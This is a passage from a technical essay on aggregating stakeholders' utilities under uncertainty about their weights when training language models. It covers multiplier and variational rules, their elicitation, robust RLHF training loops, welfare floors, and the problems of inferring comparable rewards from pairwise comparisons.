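φ(μ) = the lowest θ·R(ν‖π) among all ν whose mean weights are μ

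A penalty built this way does express uncertainty about weights. It is 0 at the mean weights, larger for weight vectors that she can reach only by distorting her probabilities more, and infinite for any vector that is not an average of ones she considers possible.

Under this construction, the multiplier rule would express uncertainty about which one person should get all the weight. If π puts probability qᵢ on the vector that gives all the weight to person i, the weighted sum under that vector is Uᵢ, and the score becomes −θ log Σᵢ qᵢ·exp(−Uᵢ/θ), which is the multiplier rule. On this reading, giving the company a reference weight of 0.05 means there is a 5 per cent chance that only the company matters. Hardly any developer believes that, and this implied chance explains why the company gained so much influence. For the multiplier rule to score the plain assistant at 0.745, as the developer's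 actual hypotheses do, she would have to raise θ from 0.25 to about 1.25.

The drawback is that she needs probabilities over weight vectors, which φ was meant to make unnecessary. A follower of Ellsberg might say that nobody can justify the 20 per cent. But a penalty for every conceivable weight vector is no easier to justify, and people can at least discuss two hypotheses with rough probabilities.

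### Experts and stakeholders

It is most natural to treat weights as unknown when they measure the credibility of experts. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang, 2024) studies a decision maker who averages experts' probabilities using credibility weights. A cautious version of the rule takes the lowest expected utility over a set of such weights, so it has the same form as a minimum over weights for people.

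In one of Yang's thought experiments, Alice gives a 90 per cent chance to no disease outbreak and 10 per cent to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. If the decision maker gives their updated beliefs equal weight, she assigns each case a 50 per cent chance. This ignores the fact that Alice had thought an outbreak unlikely, which counts against her. If the decision maker instead averages their original beliefs and then updates on the news, the chance of a mild outbreak is 0.05/0.55, or 9 per cent, because the news makes Bob more credible relative to Alice.

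A stakeholder's weight cannot change in a comparable way. If the parent predicts exam results badly, the developer should discount her predictions, but her interests count as much as before. Aggregating experts' views also doesn't require comparing utilities between people. In Yang's model, the experts disagree only about probabilities, and the decision maker applies her own utility function throughout.

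Missing information can also justify caution about experts. In another of Yang's examples, after a patient's diagnostic test, Alice puts the chance that he is healthy at 90 per cent and Bob at 80 per cent. A decision maker who sees only these figures cannot tell whether the test raised, lowered or did not change the experts' estimates, and may reasonably be more pessimistic than one who saw the earlier estimates. Yang proves that this kind of pessimism implies the uncertainty-aversion axiom in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model. A developer who lacks information about her stakeholders can use the same argument, but only for doubt that more information would remove.

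The rest is moral uncertainty. If there is a right answer about how much the parent should count and the developer does not know it, she can assign probabilities to the possible answers and calculate φ from them. If there is no right answer, it seems more accurate to call her undecided than uncertain. A rule that always produces a complete ranking then hides her indecision, which she may prefer to admit.

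### Leaving options unranked

The developer could rank one option above another only if it does better under every admissible weight vector. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, analyse planners of this type, who have several utility functions, each a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. If the developer requires only that the student, the teacher and the parent each get a weight of at least 0.2, she cannot rank any two of the three homework policies. That is an honest account of her position, but she still has to train the assistant to follow some policy.

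A planner can also go wrong by staying undecided just because everybody affected is undecided. In an example from Kurata and Nakamura (2025), *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Ann gets 30 from a reform in one state of the world and −70 in the other, while Bob gets the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Each thinks the probability of Ann's good state is between 20 and 80 per cent, so neither can say which option is better. Yet the reform gives them −40 in total in both states, so a planner who weights them equally should reject it.

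There is also a graded version of unanimity, which lets far-fetched weights object only when a lot is at stake. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, uses it for probabilities. For weights, option f is at least as good as g if

Σᵢ μᵢUᵢ(f) + φ(μ) ≥ Σᵢ μᵢUᵢ(g) for every μ

A vector can block the ranking only if it favours g by more than its own penalty. This rule uses φ only to measure plausibility and takes no minimum over scores, but its ranking can be intransitive. With the squared penalty, P is at least as good as a coin toss between P and Q, and the toss is at least as good as Q, but P is not at least as good as Q. The toss halves the differences in utility, so no vector favours the toss over P, or Q over the toss, by more than its penalty. But some vectors with a weight of about 0.53 on C favour Q over P by more than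 their penalties. Nakamura accepts such violations in order to combine graded plausibility with incompleteness.

Unanimity ranks only some pairs of options, so the developer needs a rule for the rest. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive their criterion from a cautious rule, in which the decision maker takes a sure payoff over an uncertain option unless unanimity supports the uncertain one. When the rule is applied to people, a sure payoff corresponds to equal utilities, so the developer chooses equal utilities whenever the weight vectors disagree, which adds a concern for equality to the criterion.

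A theorem by Kurata and Nakamura shows how strong the effect can be. They require that if everyone has the same tastes and even one person prefers a sure outcome to an uncertain option, society must also prefer the sure outcome. Only maximin satisfies this requirement together with the Pareto principle, continuity and independence of inessential expansion, so in effect any individual can veto a risk. They note that their result parallels an earlier one about a single decision maker, which uses a set of probability distributions where theirs uses a set of weights over people.

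### Other ways to be cautious

Minimax regret is cautious without favouring equality as such. It scores an option by the most its weighted sum can fall short of the best available one under any admissible weights. If A, B and C must each have a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, P falls short of Q by at most 0.055, and Q falls short of P by up to 0.14. The developer therefore chooses P, but would choose Q if they compared the options' lowest weighted sums over the same weights.

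But regret depends on which other policies are available. Suppose she could also adopt a third policy that gives A, B and C utilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 1. P's largest shortfall rises to 0.16, Q's stays at 0.14, and the third policy's is 0.26. She now chooses Q, although the only change is the addition of a policy she does not choose. This cannot happen under a variational rule, as long as the new policy does not alter anybody's normalised utilities.

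A developer may also act as if she had many sets of weights at once. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, asks how a planner can put a single value on a risk that affects several groups. He requires the value to depend only on the distribution of outcomes, never to fall when the distribution improves for everyone, and to add up across independent risks. The planner's value must then be an average, over various weight vectors q and degrees of risk sensitivity a, of

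(1/a)·log E[exp(a·q·X)]

where X lists the groups' payoffs, q·X is their weighted sum, and a negative a means aversion to risk. If the payoffs are certain, each term is just their weighted sum, so choices between sure outcomes reveal only the average weights. The spread around that average appears only in choices that involve risk.

In the example of the school with one licence and two students who both want it, suppose the planner's weight vectors are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), in equal measure, with a = −1. Giving the licence to either student is worth 0.5, the average of 0.2 and 0.8. Tossing a coin is worth 0.456, because under each weight vector the toss is a gamble between 0.2 and 0.8. This planner therefore prefers to give the licence to one student outright, whereas the multiplier rule with θ = 1 assigns 0.5 to the toss and 0.38 to giving the licence outright. A planner's attitude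 to coin tosses can therefore show which kind of spread in the weights, if either, describes her. Anyone who shares Diamond's view of the toss should find Whitmeyer's planner unattractive for decisions of this sort.

Lastly, the developer could separate the weightings she can defend from those she fears she has overlooked. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from misspecification in this way. Their decision maker has a set of candidate models, each with a substantive motivation, but suspects that none is exactly right. She therefore also considers distributions outside the set and penalizes each one according to how far it is from the nearest candidate, as in the version of the multiplier rule with several reference vectors.

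For weights, the candidates might be equal weights, weights in proportion to the number of people affected, and weights based on a contract. It is less clear what the outer penalty would guard against. A statistical model approximates a process that exists whether or not anyone has described it correctly, but there is little reason to let a weight vector affect the choice if no legal or moral argument supports it. The developer may fairly reply that she has not thought of every argument. But if she gives the outer penalty much influence, the company's interests can again decide the choice. Suppose her candidates are the two hypotheses about the company's standing and all the mixtures of them. The lowest weighted sum over the candidates alone favours the plain assistant by 0.6 to 0.588. If she adds a relative-entropy penalty around them with a coefficient of 0.25, the advertising assistant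 wins by 0.561 to 0.318. A developer who wants this extra protection should set the coefficient much higher, or keep the cap on the company's weight.

### Eliciting φ and θ

The developer can find her penalty by asking what level of utility, given to everyone, would be just as good as a given policy. That level is the policy's score, and the penalty at any weight vector must be at least the score minus the policy's weighted sum. If she considers P as good as 0.5 for everyone, her penalty for putting all the weight on C must be at least 0.3, because P's weighted sum there is 0.2.

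A result in the *Online Appendix for "Making Decisions under Model Misspecification"* provides a test for which vectors have no penalty. To apply it to weights, the developer picks a vector, such as equal weights, and calculates each policy's weighted sum under it. For each policy, she then asks whether she would be content to replace it with one that gives everyone that amount. If she would refuse even once, the vector's penalty is positive. If she would always agree, she can set the penalty to 0 without changing any of her choices.

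When the reference weights are known, one answer determines θ in the multiplier rule and a second tests the rule. If the reference weights are equal and she judges P as good as giving everyone 0.5, θ is about 0.38. The rule then implies that an option giving A and B 1 and C 0 is as good as giving everyone 0.37. If she says 0.5 instead, which would require a θ of 0.72, no single θ fits both answers and she needs a different penalty.

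These answers combine her doubts about the weights with her dislike of inequality. To separate the two, she can answer each question twice, once as things stand and once assuming that an accepted authority has fixed the weights as equal. Strzalecki's pair of bets separates risk from ambiguity by a similar comparison. Suppose she values P at 0.5 as things stand and at 0.6 once the weights are fixed. The second value is slightly below P's weighted sum of 0.633, so she dislikes inequality a little, about as much as the multiplier rule with θ = 1.5 would imply. Her doubts account for the further drop to 0.5.

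The questions have to be about whole policies. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that the usual comparisons of two responses to one prompt can miss priorities such as egalitarianism, proportionality and equal treatment. These concern a decision rule as a whole, so the right choice under them in one case depends on what happens in others. Suppose the assistant has to help one of two students first every morning. Someone who thinks it should alternate may have no preference about Monday and none about Tuesday, so her separate answers would not reveal that she favors alternating. Flanigan and Si prove that such comparisons cannot identify the most strongly interdependent priorities at all, even if the learner knows in advance that they may exist.

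They also recommend letting people say they cannot decide. Someone whose priorities conflict may otherwise answer arbitrarily, and the learner will wrongly treat the answer as a preference. In their simulations, forced answers caused large errors by some measures and modest ones by others. Reports of indecision also considerably reduced the number of questions needed.

If the developer can say only that P is worth between 0.45 and 0.55 to everyone, θ lies between about 0.27 and 0.61. Q scores about 0.58 throughout that range, so she can choose Q over P without giving a more precise answer.

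## Using the rule to train a model

A developer who has reference weights and a value of θ can score any finished policy. But training a language model changes its behaviour in many small steps, rather than selecting from a short list of finished policies, and at each step she needs to know which change would raise the score.

### The training loop

In machine learning, a policy π gives a probability to each possible response to each prompt. Suppose the developer has a learned reward rᵢ(x, y) for each group of stakeholders, which estimates how much group i likes response y to prompt x, and suppose these rewards share a scale (a large assumption). Then Uᵢ(π) is the group's average reward over the prompts that users send and the responses that the model gives. She repeats four steps:

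1. Sample prompts and responses, and average each group's rewards to estimate Uᵢ(π).
2. Set the weights μᵢ in proportion to qᵢ·exp(−Uᵢ/θ).
3. Give each response the reward Σᵢ μᵢ·rᵢ(x, y) and take a policy-gradient step, which adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Step 3 treats the weights as constants, although they depend on the policy. This causes no error. In the derivative of −θ log Σᵢ qᵢ·exp(−Uᵢ/θ), the factor −θ cancels the −1/θ from the exponent, which leaves

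∇W(π) = Σᵢ μᵢ*·∇Uᵢ(π)

The same result holds for other penalties by the envelope theorem. For these penalties, the developer replaces step 2 with a numerical search for the minimising weights.

Suppose an assistant can handle each conversation using policy P (utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for A, B and C) or policy Q (0.6, 0.6 and 0.55), and training adjusts only the share of each. Reference weights are equal, θ is 1, and the model starts by using P in every conversation. The minimising weights are then 0.24, 0.27 and 0.49. With these weights, Q's weighted sum is 0.576 and P's is 0.531, so the first step shifts some conversations to Q. As C's utility rises, C's weight falls, and training settles at about half P and half Q, where the weights are 0.28, 0.30 and 0.42 and the two policies have equal weighted sums. The mixture scores 0.594, while P and Q score 0.583 each. If the developer had kept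 the weights from the first step, training would have ended with Q in every conversation.

Mixing two policies mixes every group's utilities in the same proportion, and W is concave. Training therefore could not get stuck at a local maximum below the global one if the model could adopt any distribution of responses. It could still get stuck when adjusting a neural network's parameters. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, describe a similar loop as a game between the model and an opponent who sets the weights. If neither player does much worse over time than its best fixed choice would have, their average play approaches an equilibrium. The proof requires a convex problem, so they treat the result as a guide for language models.

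Their groups are sets of prompts of similar difficulty, not people, but the mathematics is nearly the same. They reward the opponent for spreading weight evenly, with strength 1/η. This turns the highest group loss into a soft maximum that exceeds it by at most log m/η for m groups. If the reference weights are equal, the same bound applies to the multiplier score, with θ in place of 1/η. With ten groups, a developer who wants to guarantee a score within 0.01 of maximin needs a θ of about 0.004. The weights would then change sharply in response to tiny differences in estimated utility.

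### Two other safeguards

Most training of this kind already includes a relative-entropy penalty that has nothing to do with stakeholders. In the usual objective, as Halpern and colleagues state it, the developer maximises average reward minus a multiple of the relative entropy between the new policy and the starting model, π₀. This keeps the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. A developer who uses both penalties solves

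max over π, min over μ of [Σᵢ μᵢ·Uᵢ(π) + θ·R(μ‖q) − τ·R(π‖π₀)]

where τ sets the strength of the second penalty and R(π‖π₀) is an average over prompts. The signs differ because one penalty restrains the minimisation over weights and the other restrains the maximisation over policies. If the model can adopt any distribution, the best policy mirrors the minimising weights: the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under π₀ times exp(r/τ), where r is its weighted reward.

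Raising θ keeps the weights near q, while raising τ preserves the starting model's behaviour, whoever that favours. If the model starts out behaving like P, a high enough τ leaves C with a utility of about 0.2, no matter how small θ is.

The formula for the policy can also save a lot of computing. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses the fact that, for fixed weights, the best policy is a product of single-reward policies. The developer trains one model per group with the same τ, raises each model's response probabilities to the power of that group's weight, multiplies the results together and rescales them to sum to one. She can then change the weights without retraining.

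A third kind of caution concerns errors in the reward itself. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a single reward model that imperfectly estimates the average user's preferences. Their worst case alters the rewards of responses but not people's weights. In their experiments, they scored the trained policies with a separate, more trusted reward model. Training on the worst-case reward reached a peak of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard training method) and 1.43 for minimising worst-case regret. Regret is the shortfall from the policy that would have been best under the same altered rewards.

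A developer who is certain of her weights may still need this protection. The multiplier rule does not provide it, because its total uses the same learned rewards at every weight vector.

### Prompt by prompt or over the whole policy

The loop takes the minimum once, over utilities averaged across all prompts. A developer could instead take it separately for each prompt, which can give very different results. Suppose users send two kinds of prompt equally often. The model's response to one kind gives the student 1 and the teacher 0, and its response to the other gives the student 0 and the teacher 1.

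| Rule | Minimum on each prompt, then average | Minimum over the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multiplier rule, θ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Multiplier rule, θ = 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

If a bland response gives both people 0.3 on either prompt, maximin applied prompt by prompt chooses it, and each person gets 0.3 when both could have had 0.5. The multiplier rule also chooses it with θ = 0.25, but not with θ = 1. Because every variational score is concave, the average of the separate scores is never higher than the score of the average. Taking the minimum prompt by prompt therefore always makes the rule at least as averse to inequality as taking it once over the average utilities.

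Applying the rule to each response separately is even stricter, because it gives no credit for choosing at random between responses to the same prompt, just as judging fairness after a coin toss gives no credit for the toss.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, work response by response. They combine the rewards of N individuals as

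(1/α)·log[(1/N)·Σᵢ exp(α·rᵢ)]

For negative α, this is the multiplier score with equal reference weights and θ = −1/α. (A positive α gives a soft maximum, which favours whoever is best off.) They justify the formula by axioms, including that equal gains for everyone should not affect the choice and that indifferent people should not influence it. The approach is convenient because the developer only has to replace the reward function in her training code. To take the minimum over the whole policy, she has to track each group's average and use the same weights on every prompt.

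Wang and colleagues show when a worst-case problem splits into separate problems. They limit reward errors on each prompt separately, so the opponent can choose the worst errors for every prompt at once, and a fully flexible model can solve each prompt independently. A shared weight vector prevents this split, because giving the teacher more weight on one prompt gives her more weight on all the others.

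Taking the minimum over the whole policy suits people who use an assistant often and whose gains on one prompt make up for losses on another. It is a poor choice when a single loss can be serious, since good recipes do not make up for dangerous medical advice. Group averages can also mislead. If half the students send only prompts that give them a utility of 1 and the other half send only prompts that give them 0, the group's average of 0.5 describes none of them. A developer could compromise by using separate weights for each topic.

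### Experiments with groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train language models with a hard minimum. They first group annotators by assigning each one to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, refitting each model to its own annotators, and repeating until the groups stop changing. They then find the group with the lowest utility over the whole policy and take a PPO step on that group's reward alone. *MPO* (2025) connects this to training with fixed weights by minimising the fixed-weight objective over the weights, which gives the max-min objective.

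Their larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the original, with GPT-4 judging by each group's preferences.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard minimum over groups | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| One reward model, equal numbers | 56.0 | 52.0 |
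| One reward model, ten A for each B | 55.1 | 45.1 |

With ten times as many annotators from A, the single reward model predicted only 42 per cent of B's choices, which is worse than guessing, and training on it left B worse off than with the original model. The test used only 50 prompts, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. But the minority did 10 to 15 points better under the hard minimum than under the ten-to-one reward model in all three datasets. The majority did no worse under the hard minimum, which suggests that the groups' wishes were fairly compatible.

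A hard minimum can switch all the weight back and forth between two groups that are nearly tied. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, also aim at the worst-off group, but they adjust the weights as training goes on. They fit the language model directly to people's comparisons, without a reward model, and give more weight to groups whose comparisons the model fits badly. However, a group's comparisons can be hard to fit for reasons other than low utility. If its members answer at random, the loss on their comparisons cannot fall below log 2, or 0.69, whereas for a group that agrees 95 per cent of the time it can fall to 0.20. The inconsistent group would get more weight even when no change in the model could lower its loss any further.

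In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) used the training loop closest to the multiplier rule's. They trained three small models to match survey answers from different countries and from demographic groups in the United States. The reward measured how close the trained model's answers came to another model's predictions of each group's answers. They kept a running average h of each group's rewards and set the weights in proportion to exp((1 − h)/0.1). These are the multiplier rule's minimising weights for equal reference weights and θ = 0.1, with h as the utility. A group whose average is 0.07 lower than another's gets about twice the weight.

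In predicting how answers were distributed in each country, this method beat the hard minimum on the average score and the worst country's score for all three models. With Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average was 0.861 and the lowest country scored 0.843. The results on the American data were less uniform. When Llama-3.2-3B had to rank answers, the hard minimum produced a slightly higher score for the worst-off group (0.294 versus 0.285) but a considerably lower average (0.434 versus 0.499). With the smallest model, the hard minimum had the better average on the distribution task (0.823 versus 0.780).

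Surprisingly, a hard minimum left the worst-off country with less. One likely reason is that it discards information from the other groups' rewards, which is useful when the groups want similar things. Srewa and colleagues also switch to a plain average once rewards are nearly equal, and the final country results were well past that threshold. The adaptive weights therefore had their effect earlier in training, so these scores provide little evidence of how the method would settle a lasting conflict.

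Xiong and Singh use a different method for non-linear aggregation. The developer specifies a set of acceptable utility lists, and training reduces the distance between the policy's list and that set. She uses the direction to the nearest acceptable list as the weights in an ordinary weighted-sum problem, and updates them as the policy improves. Suppose she wants every group to have a utility of at least 0.55, and three groups currently have 0.5, 0.5 and 0.35. The nearest acceptable list gives each group 0.55, so the gaps are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2, and the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1 to 4. If she sets the required level close to the highest that all groups can reach together, the result approximates maximin.

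The entries in the list can also be objectives such as safety and helpfulness. Each group then has its own acceptable set, and the developer can aim for the overlap or minimise a combined measure of the distances to the sets. Xiong and Singh define their sets by power means, under which adding the same amount to every entry can change a ranking. But the utility lists that reach a given variational score also form a convex set, so the method should work for variational rules too.

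The reasoning experiments by Panaganti and colleagues link a penalty to the weights most explicitly. Reweighting prompts by difficulty raised the share of test problems that a four-billion-parameter model solved within eight attempts from 56.3 to 63.7 per cent. That is encouraging for the optimisation method, but a model can learn to solve hard mathematics problems without getting worse at easy ones. With stakeholders, a group may be badly off because the others want the opposite, so helping that group can make the others worse off.

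No published study appears to have trained a model with an explicit penalty on the weights of groups of people. Park and colleagues use an equivalent formula without the penalty, and Srewa and colleagues choose similar weights to help groups that have fallen behind. Neither study starts from a developer's uncertainty about how much each group should count, so there is no experimental evidence yet on how to turn that uncertainty into reference weights and θ for training.

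### Noisy estimates and small groups

The loop sets weights from estimated utilities, and errors in the estimates do not cancel out. With θ = 0.1, an estimate that is 0.15 too low multiplies a group's weight (before rescaling) by 4.5, and one that is 0.15 too high divides it by 4.5. The average of the two results is about 2.4 times the correct weight. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, they multiply the weight by exp(s²/(2θ²)) on average.

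This favours small groups because their estimates are noisier. Suppose the developer measures each group's utility on its own members' conversations, and the standard deviation of rewards between conversations is 0.3. For a group with 100 conversations in a batch, s is 0.03 and the weight is about 5 per cent too high on average. For a group with four conversations, s is 0.15 and the weight is on average about three times what it should be. A hard minimum also favours small groups. If nine groups with 100 conversations each and one group with four are all equally well off, the small group will have the lowest estimated utility about 38 per cent of the time.

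A running average reduces the error in the estimates. Srewa and colleagues keep 80 per cent of the old average at each step and add 20 per cent of the new estimate. If errors are independent between batches, this cuts their standard deviation to a third, and the small group's weight is then only 13 per cent too high, but the weights lag a few steps behind the policy.

Panaganti and colleagues saw a similar effect on a benchmark of mathematics problems. Without smoothing, the weight became concentrated on about 12 groups of prompts. With smoothing and a correction for how often each group appeared, it stayed spread over about 24. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9 per cent with ordinary training, 37.7 with the unsmoothed weights and 39.6 with the smoothed ones. They also mixed in a small uniform weight for every group and capped the largest weights, which limits the damage from any single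 bad estimate.

Smoothing removes only errors that change from batch to batch. A reward model fitted to a few dozen comparisons from a small group will make the same mistakes every time, and the loop may train the model hard on those mistakes. The developer needs more data from that group or a higher θ. The number of comparisons each annotator makes also matters. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split, with strong preferences on both sides. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the different types of annotator, which makes egalitarian objectives possible.

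Some estimates may be wrong because people exaggerate. Park and colleagues give an example in which annotators state how strongly they favour each of two answers, and the developer takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales the two figures to add up to 100. One annotator favours the first answer by 60 to 40, and all the others favour the second by 80 to 20. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets one third. If the lone annotator claims to favour it by 87 to 13, the result is about 60 to 40, which is her true preference. Park and colleagues suggest charging annotators for the effect their reports have on others, which would be hard to do with the users of a chatbot.

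### Hard limits on harm

A developer can also forbid outcomes that are too bad for anyone, instead of adjusting weights gradually. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) keep the weights wᵢ fixed and maximise the weighted sum of utilities subject to a floor on each person's welfare. They assume that everyone's utility is linear in known features of a response, and that the developer knows roughly which choices the model will face. The model's "impact" is a list of numbers showing how far its choices favour each feature on average. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these numbers, so every floor is a linear constraint and the task is a linear optimisation problem.

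The solution also maximises a weighted sum with weights wᵢ + ηᵢ, where the extra weight ηᵢ is 0 for anyone above their floor. In the earlier example of P and Q, with equal weights and a floor of 0.4 for C, the developer would like to use P throughout, but the floor limits it to 43 per cent of conversations. A, B and C then get utilities of 0.73, 0.69 and 0.40, and C's extra weight is 0.14, added to the original 0.33. The multiplier rule with θ = 1 leaves C with a utility of 0.37, because it raises C's weight without guaranteeing C any particular utility.

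That promise is the main attraction of a floor, and it is easier to explain to the people affected than a value of θ. But the floor does nothing for someone just above it, however far behind the others they are. It can also be impossible to meet. No mixture of P and Q gives C 0.6, so a floor of 0.6 leaves the developer with no solution, whereas the multiplier rule always ranks the available options. If she sets everyone's floor at the highest level that all can reach together, she gets a maximin solution and can use the weighted sum to break ties.

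Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to the preferences of 2,387 annotators over language-model responses. They set zero welfare at what a person would get if the model chose between two responses at random. Maximising total welfare left some annotators below zero, as did ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from a small number of annotators whose floors were hard to meet. Protecting everyone individually can therefore give a few people with unusual tastes a lot of influence, much as the multiplier rule did for the company that sold model answers.

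A developer can limit that influence by setting floors for groups, although individual members may then fall below them. Either kind of floor is only as reliable as the features used to describe people's preferences. The experiment used 15 features for its annotators, and if they omit what someone cares about most, the calculation can put that person above the floor when they are below it.

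## Common normalised utilities and learned rewards

The scores so far assume that a utility of 0.2 means the same for C as it would for A. The variational rule relies on this assumption more than a fixed weighted sum does. People's comparisons of responses do not provide utilities that satisfy it.

### Units and levels

Two people's utilities have comparable units if a gain of 0.1 matters equally to both. They have comparable levels if a utility of 0.2 means that both are equally badly off. A fixed weighted sum needs only comparable units. Suppose the developer has misjudged C's level and should have added 0.7 to C's utility under both policies. P then gives A, B and C 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and Q gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 1.25. (The last figure is off the 0–1 scale, but the formulas still work.) At equal weights, both weighted sums rise by the same amount, so P stays ahead by 0.05. Under the multiplier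 rule with θ = 0.25, the correction reverses the choice:

| | P | Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 0.439 | 0.582 | Q |
| C's utility 0.7 higher under both | 0.862 | 0.692 | P |

The rule chose Q to protect C, and C no longer needs protection.

The multiplier rule ranks options by the sum of qᵢ·exp(−Uᵢ/θ), where a lower total is better. Adding c to one person's utility therefore has the same effect on choices as multiplying their reference weight qᵢ by exp(−c/θ). At θ = 0.25, the correction of 0.7 is equivalent to cutting C's reference weight from 33 to 3 per cent. For any variational rule, adding cᵢ to each person's utility is the same as adding Σᵢ μᵢcᵢ to the penalty φ. A developer who knows about a difference in levels can therefore correct for it by adjusting q or φ.

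She can also adjust θ to correct for a mistake that scales everyone's utilities by the same factor. Since the penalty is measured in units of utility, multiplying all the utilities by k has the same effect on choices as dividing θ by k. Ordinary training has a similar property. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that when utilities are linear in features of the response, multiplying them by a positive number does not change which policies training can produce as the developer varies the strength of the pull towards the starting model.

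A mistake in only one person's units is harder to repair. If that person's utility is multiplied by k, a developer using a fixed weighted sum could divide the person's weight by k. Under the multiplier rule, the person's term becomes qᵢ·exp(−kUᵢ/θ), which in effect replaces θ with θ/k for that person alone. Changing q or the common θ cannot undo this.

### What comparisons reveal

The Bradley–Terry model describes one person's choices between two responses to a prompt x as

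P(i prefers y to z) = σ(βᵢ·[Uᵢ(x, y) − Uᵢ(x, z)])

where βᵢ measures how closely person i's choices follow their utilities. Standard practice leaves βᵢ out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. If the developer fits a separate reward to each person's comparisons, then with unlimited data she obtains

rᵢ(x, y) = βᵢ·Uᵢ(x, y) + cᵢ(x)

The constant cᵢ(x) can be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the model's probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so raising both by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

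Ordinary training can ignore this constant because it does not affect which responses to a prompt are better than others, but the multiplier rule needs it to set the weights. The constants, averaged over prompts, add an unknown amount to each person's utility under every policy, the kind of error that reversed the choice between P and Q. A hard minimum over learned rewards has the same weakness, because the constants can determine which group looks worst off.

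One possible remedy is to set everyone's average reward under the starting model to 0, but in this example the developer then keeps whichever policy she started with. If the model starts with P, she subtracts P's utilities from those of both policies, so P scores 0. Q then gives A, B and C −0.3, −0.2 and 0.35, and scores −0.164 at θ = 0.25. If the model starts with Q, Q scores 0 and P scores −0.118. Everybody counts as equally well off at the start, so the rule protects people from losses, but how badly the starting model served them doesn't affect the scores.

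The unit of a learned reward is also a problem, because it depends on how noisy a person's choices are. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every difference in quality, so someone who would have picked the better option 90 per cent of the time picks it only 75 per cent of the time. Suppose the student and the teacher care equally about whether the homework assistant gives a full solution or refuses. The student picks the full solution in 90 per cent of comparisons, while the teacher, who answers in a hurry, picks refusal in 75 per cent. The fitted difference is 2.2 for the student but only 1.1 for the teacher, because her choices are noisier, so the full solution wins with equal weights. Maximin also chooses it if the developer centres each person's two rewards on 0, because the worst-off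 person then gets −0.55 from the full solution and −1.1 from refusal.

Some methods do estimate how reliable each annotator is. The methods reviewed in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) can do this because they assume that all annotators share the same underlying scores, and they treat any departure from those scores as error. This assumption suits questions with a right answer. But these methods could give the student or the teacher a negative reliability and reverse all of that person's answers, even though both answered sincerely.

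The inferred rewards also depend on the assumed shape of the noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that the link function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of choice, encodes this assumption. Under the logistic function, a response that wins 99.9 per cent of the time has 3.1 times the reward advantage of one that wins 90 per cent. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the ratio is 2.4.

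A developer can at least test whether any single reward fits the comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that one does if and only if the log-odds of the choices sum to 0 around every loop of responses. Suppose a group has three equally common rankings, x–y–z, y–z–x and z–x–y. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each two times in three. Each log-odds is 0.69, and the loop sums to 2.08, so no reward fits. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) traces such cycles to annotators who want different things, which is a reason to fit separate rewards to individuals or small groups. Passing the test does not show that the reward measures what people value, because choices made out of a habit of picking the more concise answer would also pass. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* also shows that, without further restrictions,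 comparisons are not enough to separate considered preferences from such habits and lapses of attention.

### How much comparisons can lose

These problems can be serious even for a developer who wants only the highest average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility can be lost. It assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each user chooses by a Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that the number of users is unlimited. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations.

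The lower bound comes from a population in which comparisons give no information about which response is best. With β = 5, a user for whom two responses differ by the full range picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. About 20 per cent of users get utility 1 from response a and 0 from every other response. The remaining 80 per cent get 0 from a and 0.1 from every other response. The minority almost always picks a, while the majority picks the other response only 62 per cent of the time. These effects cancel, so every response wins half of its comparisons, even though a has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08. If there are many responses, a developer with one comparison per user can do no better than guess which one is a.

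In the worst such case, the distortion is

(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

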